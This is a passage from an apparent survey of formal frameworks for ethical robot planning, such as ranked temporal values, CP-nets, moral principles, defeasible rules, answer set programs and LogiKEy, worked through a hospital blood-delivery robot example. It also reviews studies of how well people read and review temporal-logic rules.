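Comparing sets of values by inclusion can leave two plans unranked. If courtesy and punctuality share a tier, asking satisfies courtesy and sounding the horn satisfies punctuality, so away from the theatre neither plan ranks above the other. A sum can represent this only as a tie, which would mean that the plans are equally good rather than incomparable.

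To see why, add a third value to that tier, that the robot leaves no tyre marks, and suppose that it can ask with or without leaving marks. Asking without marks ranks above asking with marks, but neither ranks above or below a horn plan that leaves marks. A weighted sum that ties the horn plan with asking and leaving marks must rank asking without marks above the horn plan, so no choice of weights can reproduce this ordering.

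If each value counts as a separate moral consideration, the inclusion test within a single tier is the same one that Kolker and colleagues use to discard policies in the first stage of their planner. The test may not discard many policies, because with ten values in one tier, up to 252 different sets of satisfied values can remain, none containing another.

### One change at a time

In a CP-net, the designer could state separate preferences for safe over unsafe, not annoying over annoying, and on time over late. This leaves asking and the horn incomparable, even near the theatre. To rank asking above the horn, every step in a chain from asking to the horn would have to make the outcome worse, but the change from late to on time makes it better. Boutilier and colleagues point out that separate preferences like these don't settle trade-offs.

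The designer can make asking preferable to sounding the horn near the theatre by letting the preference about punctuality depend on safety. Being on time is better than being late if the robot has been safe, but worse if it has been unsafe. A chain of worsening flips then leads from asking to sounding the horn.

| Outcome | What made it worse |
|---|---|
| Safe, not annoying, late (asking) | Starting point |
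| Unsafe, not annoying, late | Safe is better than unsafe |
| Unsafe, not annoying, on time | If unsafe, late is better than on time |
| Unsafe, annoying, on time (horn near the theatre) | Not annoying is better than annoying |

This gives the right choice for a strange reason. If the person is wearing headphones and only the horn will work, the net ranks sounding the horn and delivering the blood late above sounding it and delivering the blood on time. Away from the theatre, asking and the horn are still incomparable, because the chain between them has to pass through an unsafe outcome and no worsening flip leads back to a safe one. Making the preference about punctuality depend on courtesy as well would rank asking above the horn there too, but it would also rank late above on time whenever the robot had annoyed someone.

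Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, show that this problem affects every CP-net meant to express a strict ranking of independent values. A CP-net changes one variable at a time, so any chain from "safe and late" to "unsafe and on time" passes through another outcome, but a strict ranking of safety over punctuality has no outcome between those two.

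They also study a richer kind of statement, which can include the words "whatever the other values are". Three such statements express the whole strict ranking:

- Safe is better than unsafe, whatever the other two values are.
- Not annoying is better than annoying, whether or not the robot is on time.
- On time is better than late, other things being equal.

Without the "whatever" clause, a designer can replace the statement about safety with a list of statements that each change several values at once. Fargier and Mengin's list has 3ⁿ statements for n other values, which is 9 here and 59,049 for ten other values. CP-nets can also be much longer than necessary. If punctuality is desirable only when ten other things have gone right, the table for punctuality needs 1,024 rows, but eleven conditional statements can express the same preference.

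For this errand, a lexicographic preference tree works better than a CP-net. A program compares two plans by starting at the top of the tree and following the branches until it reaches a value on which they differ. The tree could start with whether the delivery is urgent, which is the same for both plans. The urgent branch would rank safety first, then punctuality, then courtesy, and the other branch would put courtesy before punctuality. One tree then covers both of Grandi and colleagues' rankings. Comparing two plans takes polynomial time with the tree, while for CP-nets it is PSPACE-complete in general. But a tree with one value at each node can't express every order, because in some orders no single value matters most throughout.

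### Verdicts under six moral principles

The principles of Lindner and colleagues need numbers for good and bad facts. Suppose the robot's goal, delivering the blood, is worth 10, danger is worth −4, annoyance −2 and delay −1, and no action is bad in itself.

| Principle | Ask | Horn, far | Horn, near | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
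| Utilitarianism | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Do no harm | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Asimovian principle | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Double effect | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |

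Only utilitarianism distinguishes asking from sounding the horn. It uses the same sum as before, except that the totals of 9, 8 and 4 are each 3 points higher than the weighted scores. "Do no harm" forbids both ways of getting past the person, because the robot could have avoided the delay by not asking and the annoyance by not using the horn. "Do no instrumental harm" permits the horn even beside the operating theatre, because the danger and the annoyance are side effects. The blood still arrives if the checker deletes either one.

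A designer could use deontology to ban the horn, but each action has one number that applies everywhere, so banning the horn only near the theatre would require two actions, one for each location. The verdict on instrumental harm depends on the model. If the person in the model moves because the horn annoys them, the annoyance is a means and the horn is impermissible.

Unlike temporal logic, these principles can take into account what would have happened without the action. Suppose a fire drill is about to annoy everyone in one corridor and another corridor is quiet. If the model has no separate fact for the drill, sounding the horn produces the same history in both corridors, so any temporal-logic value is either true in both or false in both. "Do no harm" forbids the horn only in the quiet corridor, because people in the other would have been annoyed anyway.

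A planner can account for such alternatives by tracking every version of the plan with some steps left out. Benninger describes a way to guide the search with less computation, by counting the harms in the current state whether or not the robot caused them. The planner then runs the full test only on plans that reach the goal.

Some deontological rules are easy to express in temporal logic. In their 2023 sequel, Grandi and colleagues allow formulas to refer to actions, so a value can be a rule such as "the robot never sounds its horn".

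### Rules about the horn

In defeasible logic, three rules are enough to decide about the horn:

- **Ban:** the robot ought not to sound its horn.
- **Urgency:** if the delivery is urgent, the robot ought to sound its horn. This rule beats the ban.
- **Theatre:** near the theatre, the robot ought not to sound its horn. This rule beats the urgency rule.

| Delivery | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
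|---|---|---|
| Routine | Don't sound the horn | Don't sound the horn |
| Urgent | Sound the horn | Don't sound the horn |

These conclusions match the ranked values in all four situations. The designer could also make the urgency rule a defeater, which would permit the horn in an urgent case but not require it.

But the rules cover only the horn, so the designer has to add another rule telling the robot to ask when it is not allowed to use the horn. Suppose the hospital then gives the robot a flashing light that gets people to move without annoying, endangering or delaying anyone. With ranked values, the designer only has to describe what the light does, and the robot will use it because it satisfies all three values. With rules, the robot will keep asking or sounding its horn until someone writes a rule about the light.

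### Why some answer set programs are cheap to run

A designer can write the errand as an answer set program with rules like these:

- Sounding the horn near the theatre is dangerous.
- A dangerous action is forbidden.
- An action is permitted if the program can't derive that it is forbidden.

A solver can run this program in layers. It first works out what is dangerous and therefore forbidden. Once no rule adds anything new, the list of forbidden actions is final, and the solver concludes that all other actions are permitted. It never has to guess or take back a conclusion. Each pass through the rules either adds a conclusion or finishes a layer, so the solver needs only a polynomial number of passes.

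Berreby and colleagues' rule for unchanged facts makes each moment depend only on earlier ones. The rule is therefore not circular, though it may look so, and a solver that simulates a given action can work through the moments in order.

The solver can't work in layers if the negation is circular. Suppose that under one rule the robot asks unless the program can derive that it sounds the horn, and under another it sounds the horn unless the program can derive that it asks. The solver can't settle either conclusion first, and there are two possible sets of conclusions, one in which the robot asks and one in which it sounds the horn. Thirty such pairs give over a billion combinations, and other rules may eliminate nearly all of them.

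Such programs can encode the 3SAT puzzles that Lindner and colleagues used in their proofs. A pair of circular rules represents each switch, and other rules reject any setting that breaks one of the puzzle's conditions. The program has an answer set exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so deciding whether an answer set exists is NP-hard.

Planning needs circular rules to choose an action for each step, and other rules to reject sequences that miss the goal. If the designer replaces the choices with a fixed plan and no other circular negation remains, the solver only has to check that plan, which takes little computation. These computing demands apply after the solver has replaced variables with specific actions and times, which can make the program much longer.

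### Replacing time with flags

Lindner and colleagues represent temporary harms with a fact that stays true once set. Such facts can also replace temporal operators. If a flag is set whenever danger occurs, "never dangerous" becomes "the danger flag is false at the end".

In the blood-delivery example, danger, annoyance and delay already work like flags because no action makes them false again, so a test of the final state would give the same ranking of the two plans. Temporal logic is more useful for the night robot, which might open a door and close it again. The table shows how to translate some of that robot's values.

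| Value in temporal logic | Flags | Test at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The resident is never awake | "She has been awake" | The flag is false |
| The door stays closed until the robot has the pills | "The robot has had the pills" and "the door was open too early" | The first flag is true and the second is false |
| Whenever the door is open, it is closed one step later | "The door stayed open for a step" | The flag is false and the door is closed |

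Each flag doubles the number of possible states, although the robot may never reach most of them. These four flags increase the night robot's 32 states to 512. Some values need many more flags. "Ten steps after every beep, the corridor is clear" needs ten, because the robot may have beeped at any combination of the last ten steps. If flags alone have to track a formula step by step, the number needed can grow exponentially with the formula's length.

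Flags are also harder to read. The last rule in the table takes one line in temporal logic, but with flags, every action that can leave an open door open needs an extra effect. If someone later adds such an action without this effect, the robot can break the rule without the planner detecting it. It is safer for the designer to write the temporal formula and let a program add the flags.

Together, these translations let an ordinary planner work with ranked temporal values. A program turns the values into flags, the tests of those flags into soft goals and the weights into penalties. Keyder and Geffner's method then turns the soft goals into action costs. No other plan beats the lowest-cost plan, even if the designer meant to compare sets by inclusion. But the planner's output doesn't show that other plans were incomparable with it, so the robot has no indication that it could have asked a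 person to decide.

### The errand in the remaining frameworks

- **Simulation:** a robot that predicts consequences can score how late the delivery would be or how close the noise would come to the theatre, where the other notations use yes-or-no facts.
- **Belief-desire-intention agents:** asking violates only the principle of punctuality, while the horn violates at least courtesy. If courtesy ranks higher, the agent asks.
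- **Markov decision processes:** the designer can add the probability that someone ignores a polite request. If the model forbids danger and rewards speed, the robot sounds its horn only away from the theatre.
- **Several moral theories:** Kolker and colleagues' planner could treat the three values as separate theories of equal rank. Near the theatre, asking is open to one attack and the horn to two, so the robot asks. Away from the theatre, each is open to one attack, and the cheaper plan wins.
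- **Rules drafted by a language model:** if a designer uses importance levels of 3, 2 and 1 as penalties, the robot asks.

### LogiKEy: many logics in one system

The most expressive framework is LogiKEy, which Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) presented in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*. It uses higher-order logic, which can express statements about all properties of objects as well as about all objects. Higher-order logic can define many logics of duties, so the designer doesn't have to commit to one.

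For example, standard deontic logic's definition of a duty becomes:

Ought(φ) holds in situation w if, for every situation v, R(w, v) implies φ(v)

Here R(w, v) means that v is an ideal alternative to w. "The robot ought not to sound its horn" then means that it doesn't sound its horn in any ideal alternative. Once the designer has entered this definition, existing theorem provers can reason about duties, and other programs can search for counterexamples.

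Benzmüller and colleagues divide the work into three layers: the logic, the ethical or legal theory written in it, and the application. If an example gives an absurd result, the designer can change the theory or the logic itself. In their design, another program proposes actions, and the ethical reasoner checks them before the robot carries them out. For the blood errand, a designer could encode both the ranked values and the three horn rules, then use a prover to check whether the two always agree.

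Researchers have since used LogiKEy for law and language models. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) encodes parts of the Act, including its article on prohibited AI systems, in several logics, one of which can represent both an agent's actions and its obligations over time. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) treats each logic as an interchangeable module for verifying a language model's reasoning. LogiKEy is usually implemented in Isabelle/HOL, but *Many Logics, One Methodology* (2026) explains that any proof assistant with a strong enough logic would work.

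The drawback is that higher-order logic is undecidable, so a prover may run forever on some questions. But Benzmüller and colleagues note that decidable problems in simpler logics remain decidable after translation, and that the provers pass them to specialised solvers. In their case studies, undecidability often did not hinder experiments.

Unlike a designer testing rules, a robot in a corridor can't wait or rephrase the question. It would need a time limit and a default if time runs out, such as not sounding the horn. LogiKEy therefore seems better suited to testing a set of rules in advance than to checking every move.

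### Comparing the costs

Complexity results for these frameworks are easy to misread because they often concern different tasks. Checking a temporal value against one finished plan is in P, but according to Stenseke, deciding whether a temporal formula is true of every possible history is PSPACE-complete. The linear-time results for CP-nets and defeasible logic don't cover the search for a plan.

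The size of a Markov decision process is usually its number of states, while the size of an ordinary planning problem is the much smaller number of facts and actions.

An asterisk in the table marks results that can't be compared directly with the unmarked ones, because they either concern something other than a plan or use a different measure of size.

| Approach | Distinctions it can state directly | Checking a plan | Comparing two plans | Finding a plan |
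|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral principles | Means or side effect, degree, several theories | From P (deontology) to PSPACE-complete (utilitarianism) | P, by total worth only | At least as hard as ordinary planning |
| Ranked temporal values | Time, exceptions, relative importance | P | P | PSPACE-complete to decide whether a better plan exists |
| Answer set programs | Exceptions, means or side effect, degree, several theories | P without circular negation; NP-hard in general* | Same as checking* | NP-complete for a fixed number of steps* |
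| Defeasible rules | Exceptions, relative importance of rules | Linear time for the duties in one situation* | Not defined | No general result |
| CP-nets | Exceptions, some relative importance | Not defined | Quadratic time for trees; PSPACE-complete in general* | Linear time for the best outcome of an acyclic net* |
| Lexicographic trees | Exceptions, relative importance | Not defined | P* | Polynomial time for the best outcome* |
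| Simulation and belief-desire-intention agents | Degree, relative importance | Running times only* | Running times only* | Choose from a short list of options* |
| Markov decision processes with one reward | Degree, uncertainty | Polynomial in the number of states* | Polynomial in the number of states* | Polynomial in the number of states* |
| Markov decision processes with several theories | Degree, uncertainty, relative importance, several theories | Not defined | Number of histories can double with each step* | Very many policies may remain to compare* |
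| Drafted rules turned into costs | Exceptions, degree | P | P | PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning |
| LogiKEy | Whatever the chosen logic can state | Undecidable in general* | Undecidable in general* | Relies on a separate planner |

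## How well people understand each kind of framework

Researchers often describe their formal frameworks as easy to understand. Grandi and colleagues say this about comparing plans by ranked values, and Dennis and Perea del Olmo say it about rules with separate exceptions. Boutilier and colleagues designed CP-nets so that people could state preferences without giving numbers. Raha and colleagues (2022) write that formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) are "typically easy to interpret by human users".

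Few researchers have tested how well people understand these frameworks. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, explainable or transparent to people. Of the 25 they found, three cited social science research to support the claim, and none had anyone but their own authors try to interpret the formulas.

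### Explaining a plan by comparing it with another

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers contrastive questions about why a plan contains one action rather than another. In an example from an earlier paper, *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, a care robot plans to lie to an elderly man, Frank, to get him to exercise, and someone asks why it doesn't beg him instead. The answer is that the robot's plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, while the alternative is permissible because begging him is not.

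The 2022 system produces such answers in four steps:

1. The user names an alternative and picks a moral principle.
2. The program changes the planning problem so that every plan must include the alternative and satisfy the principle.
3. An ordinary planner solves the changed problem. If there is no solution, the program drops the principle but keeps the alternative, so that there is still a second plan to compare.
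4. The program works out why each plan passes or fails, and puts the two reasons side by side.

The second step depends on the principle. For deontology, the program removes all bad actions. For the "do no harm" principle, it adds a flag for each bad fact to record whether an action has produced it. For utilitarianism, it tries combinations of facts in order of their total worth until it finds one the planner can reach. The number of combinations doubles with each added fact, so this works only for small problems.

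A plan can fail for several reasons at once. If it contains two bad actions, either one makes it impermissible under deontology. A user who heard about only one might expect the plan to pass once that action is removed, so the program reports both.

### Whether the explanation gives the actual reason

These explanations come from the same definitions and numbers as the verdicts, so they give the actual reason a plan passes or fails. The robot may have chosen the plan for a different reason, because the user picks the principle and the planner may have used another one or none. For example, a robot might always take the shortest route. If a user asks for a deontological explanation of its route, the system can correctly answer that the route involves no bad actions, but the robot would have taken the same route even if it had involved some.

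Switching principles can also make an answer misleading. In one of Krarup and colleagues' examples, a system that follows "do no harm" advises a train conductor not to pull the lever in the trolley problem. When the conductor asks why not and picks utilitarianism, he learns that refraining is permissible under "do no harm" and that pulling the lever is permissible under utilitarianism. Both statements are true, but the answer omits that each option fails the other principle.

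The word "caused" can also mislead. In the 2022 system, a plan causes a harm if one of its actions has that harm as an effect and the harm remains at the end. Under Lindner and colleagues' original test, it also matters whether the harm would have happened anyway. The night robot described earlier wakes a resident just before her alarm clock would have. Under the original test, the robot did not cause harm, while the newer system would report that it caused her to wake. A listener who hears only the explanation can't tell which test the program used.

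### Predicting the robot's next verdict

Krarup and colleagues tested their explanations on 300 people recruited online and kept the responses of the 245 who took between 3 and 30 minutes. Each participant read the lever version of the trolley problem, followed by a robot's verdict and one of six explanations. Each of three principles had two explanations, one only about pulling the lever and one that also covered doing nothing.

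Participants then read the footbridge problem. They rated how likely the robot was to conclude that pushing the man is ethical, that refraining is, that both are, or that neither is. They didn't have to name the robot's principle.

| Principle | Explanation of the verdict on the lever | Correct prediction for the footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permissible, because pulling a lever isn't bad in itself | Only refraining is permissible |
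| Utilitarianism | Permissible, because saving five lives is better than saving one | Only pushing is permissible |
| Do no harm | Impermissible, because it causes one person's death | Only refraining is permissible |

The best evidence comes from comparing deontology with utilitarianism, because both permit pulling the lever. In the shorter versions, the two explanations gave the same verdict and differed only in the one-sentence reason. That sentence shifted people's predictions in the right direction: those who read the deontological reason thought the robot less likely to approve of pushing, and more likely to approve of refraining, than those who read the utilitarian one.

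Adding the comparison with doing nothing made no significant difference. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may make such comparisons by themselves.

It is less clear how well the participants understood the robot, because Krarup and colleagues compared average ratings and didn't report how many people predicted correctly. "Neither is ethical" is wrong under all three principles, but people who had read about do no harm considered it more likely than people who had read about utilitarianism did, as did people who had read the longer deontological explanation, which includes the statement that doing nothing isn't bad in itself. Every group saw explanations with the verdicts, so the study also can't show how much the explanations helped.

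The deontological explanation has an important gap because it doesn't mention pushing. Participants had to guess that the designer had marked pushing as bad, which is easy for an act that most people condemn. It would be harder to guess how a designer had classified an act like telling a resident's daughter that her mother had skipped lunch.

### Common misreadings of temporal logic

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people misunderstand LTL. The research began after two members of the team attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor an audience that knew some LTL noticed. The team first had 90 students write and answer questions, then used the most revealing questions in three further rounds with other students and with researchers.

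Several of the misreadings they found would matter for the night robot.

| Formula | Misreading | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| (not open) U pills | The robot may never get the pills, as long as the door stays closed | The robot must get the pills at some point |
| (not open) U pills | The door must open as soon as the robot has the pills | The door may stay closed after that |
| If open, then X not open | Whenever the door is open, it is closed one step later | This applies only at the first moment |

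The last formula lacks an "always" at the front. Since the door is closed at the start, every plan satisfies the formula, even one that leaves the door open all night. Leaving out "always" was the most common error when people wrote formulas. When they described formulas, the most common error was the first misreading, which half of the 57 students in the second round and 9 of the 11 in the fourth made.

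*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) added questions about the finite version of LTL, which Grandi and colleagues use for plans. The table combines results from the two projects. The questions varied, so small differences between groups don't mean much.

| Group | People | Wrong when describing a formula | Wrong when writing one |
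|---|---|---|---|
| *Standard LTL* | | | |
| Logic students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who had used or studied LTL, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Embedded-systems students before a lecture, 2022 | 31 | 48% | 66% |
| Embedded-systems students after a lecture, 2022 | 24 | 39% | 63% |
| *Standard and finite LTL* | | | |
| Students of self-programming agents, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
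| Students of self-programming agents, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| People at or linked to a symposium on finite LTL, 2023 | 24 | 20% | 34% |

Every group did worse at writing formulas than at describing them. This is a problem for ethical planning because a robot will follow a value exactly as written, even if it is written wrongly. The symposium group included leading researchers, though some of them had only 15 minutes for the test.

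In one question, participants had to write a formula meaning that a red light is on exactly once. Fourteen people, some from the symposium group, wrote one meaning that the light is on at some point and then stays off for good, which allows it to be on any number of times before that. If a designer made the same mistake when specifying that a robot beeps exactly once, the robot could beep repeatedly.

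Another formula required that whenever the light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. Each flash must be followed by another two steps later, so no finite sequence can contain a flash, but seven answers didn't account for this.

People did much better when they only had to decide whether one given sequence of states satisfied a formula. The students of self-programming agents got 2% to 3% of these questions wrong, the symposium group 8%, and the embedded-systems students 27% before their lecture and 20% after it.

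The questions were about coloured lights and a toy locomotive, which people have few strong feelings about. According to Siu and colleagues, Rick Vinter found in the 1990s that computer scientists trained in Z, another formal language, fell back on everyday reasoning when formulas referred to real things. Ethical rules are full of words like "harm" and "consent", so readers may be even more likely to read into a rule what they think it should mean.

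### Judging everything that a set of rules allows

A designer who reviews a robot's rules has to work out whether any plan that obeys them could still do harm. Siu and colleagues tested this skill with signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measurements and time limits to temporal logic. For example, an STL rule can require a robot to stay two metres away from someone for the next thirty seconds.

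In one study, 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, each saw 30 starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each position came with a set of rules for one team's plans. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could obey them.

On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

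Participants tended to approve the rules. When a rule set allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more than half the time. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

Some rules appeared as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. People preferred the English, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the formats, so unfamiliar symbols alone don't explain their difficulty with the rules.

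People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were highly confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. A reviewer who feels sure about a set of ethical rules may therefore be no more likely to be right about it than one who feels unsure.

These results raise a concern about Principles2Plan, in which a language model drafts the rules and a person approves them. The planner helps the reviewer by showing the plan that the rules lead to in the case at hand. But to judge the rules for other cases, the reviewer has to imagine plans that the planner hasn't shown, which participants in this experiment did poorly.

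### Whether training helps

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's judgement by having them work through examples. Some of the 55 participants had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the rules before they could answer "valid", or one losing route before they could answer "invalid". For some of them, a program also checked whether each route obeyed the rules. A control group answered without drawing routes.

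| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing routes | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy aren't significant, even though drawing routes took people nearly twice as long. This task had only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50% and the results aren't directly comparable with the earlier 45%. The figures leave out eight people who gave up. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Each person also had only one session.

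One participant's promising approach was to imagine that the robot wanted to get caught and check whether the rules would let it. A single losing route is enough to show that the rules don't guarantee a win, even after three winning ones. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, and having software find borderline cases for the reviewer.

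Lectures seem to help some students much more than others. In 2023, the students on the self-programming agents course answered 92% of a standard LTL test correctly after one lecture. The embedded-systems students got about 64% right on almost the same test after a lecture, some reading and an introductory quiz. The first group were computer scientists in their final year or a master's programme who had chosen a course built around temporal logic. Nurses and care workers might not resemble either group, but they would probably be more like the second.

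Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, turned the catalogue of misreadings into an online tutor. Each wrong option in its multiple-choice questions matches a known misconception. A learner who leaves out "always", for example, sees a sequence of states that shows the difference, and later gets more questions about it. By April 2025, about 254 people had given 2,261 answers, 23% of them wrong. This error rate doesn't show whether the tutor works, because it mixes early answers with later ones and people gave only about nine answers each on average.

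### Choosing rules by judging examples

People might not need to read the formulas. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) proposes PICK, a method for choosing between formulas that a language model has written. Prasad and colleagues reject asking people to confirm that a formula is right, because they expect laziness and excessive trust in the machine to make such confirmations meaningless, as has happened with security alerts.

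PICK looks for a sequence of states that satisfies one of two candidate formulas but not the other, and asks the user only whether that sequence is acceptable. Suppose the user wants a red light to be on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. One formula requires the light to be on in the first state and eventually go off for good, while the other requires it to stay off until it comes on for a single state. A sequence in which the light is on only in the second state satisfies the second formula but not the first.

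*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with people who knew essentially no LTL. Participants classified sequences to narrow down a set of candidate rules, which were answers that people had given in the earlier research on misconceptions. They classified a median of 8 sequences when there were three candidates and 13 when there were nine. This is a manageable amount of work for a rule that a robot will use for years. The method can only choose among the candidates it has, but it reports the problem if the user's answers rule out all of them.

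A similar method could work with a robot's user. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program narrows down millions of finite LTL formulas by asking a teacher to label example runs, and sometimes to answer questions in plain English. The example is a service robot that picks up and delivers objects for a user who knows what it should do but can't write it in logic. A simulated teacher replaces the user, so the example doesn't show how accurately real users would label the runs.

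Moral rules are harder for both methods. A user knows whether a light should be on twice, but may not know whether a robot should wake a frightened patient to give her a sedative. If the user answers hastily, the program will still find a formula that fits those answers perfectly.

Language models can also explain formulas in words. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models write a short explanation with each formula, matching parts of the original requirement to parts of the formula. This could help a reader notice a missing part. But a model that uses "until" incorrectly in the formula may also explain it incorrectly, so that the explanation matches what the user wanted and the formula doesn't. A sequence of states computed from the formula itself can't have this problem, so it is a better check on what the robot will do.

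### Frameworks with less evidence about people

For the other approaches, the studies that involved people mostly didn't test whether people understand the framework. Awad and colleagues' line-cutting study measured moral judgements, not whether anyone could read a preference network. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed only experts about their SLEEC rules, so they couldn't show whether a nurse would understand a chain of "unless" clauses. Svegliato and colleagues had planning and robotics experts try out their framework for Markov decision processes, which tested whether developers can use it.

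Dennis and Perea del Olmo's claim about separate exceptions is plausible because people state everyday rules in much the same way. But a reader of defeasible rules also has to keep track of which rule overrides which and notice that a defeater cancels a duty without creating the opposite one. Both are easy to miss, and the second is essential to Dennis and Perea del Olmo's example of the patient with a living will.

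The blood-delivery robot would make a good test. Ranked values and the three rules about its horn lead to the same choices in all four situations, so researchers could give nurses one version or the other and ask what the robot will do in each situation. They could then add the flashing light, which only the robot with ranked values would start using. Nurses who predicted this correctly would have understood something about the framework that memorising its verdicts couldn't have taught them.
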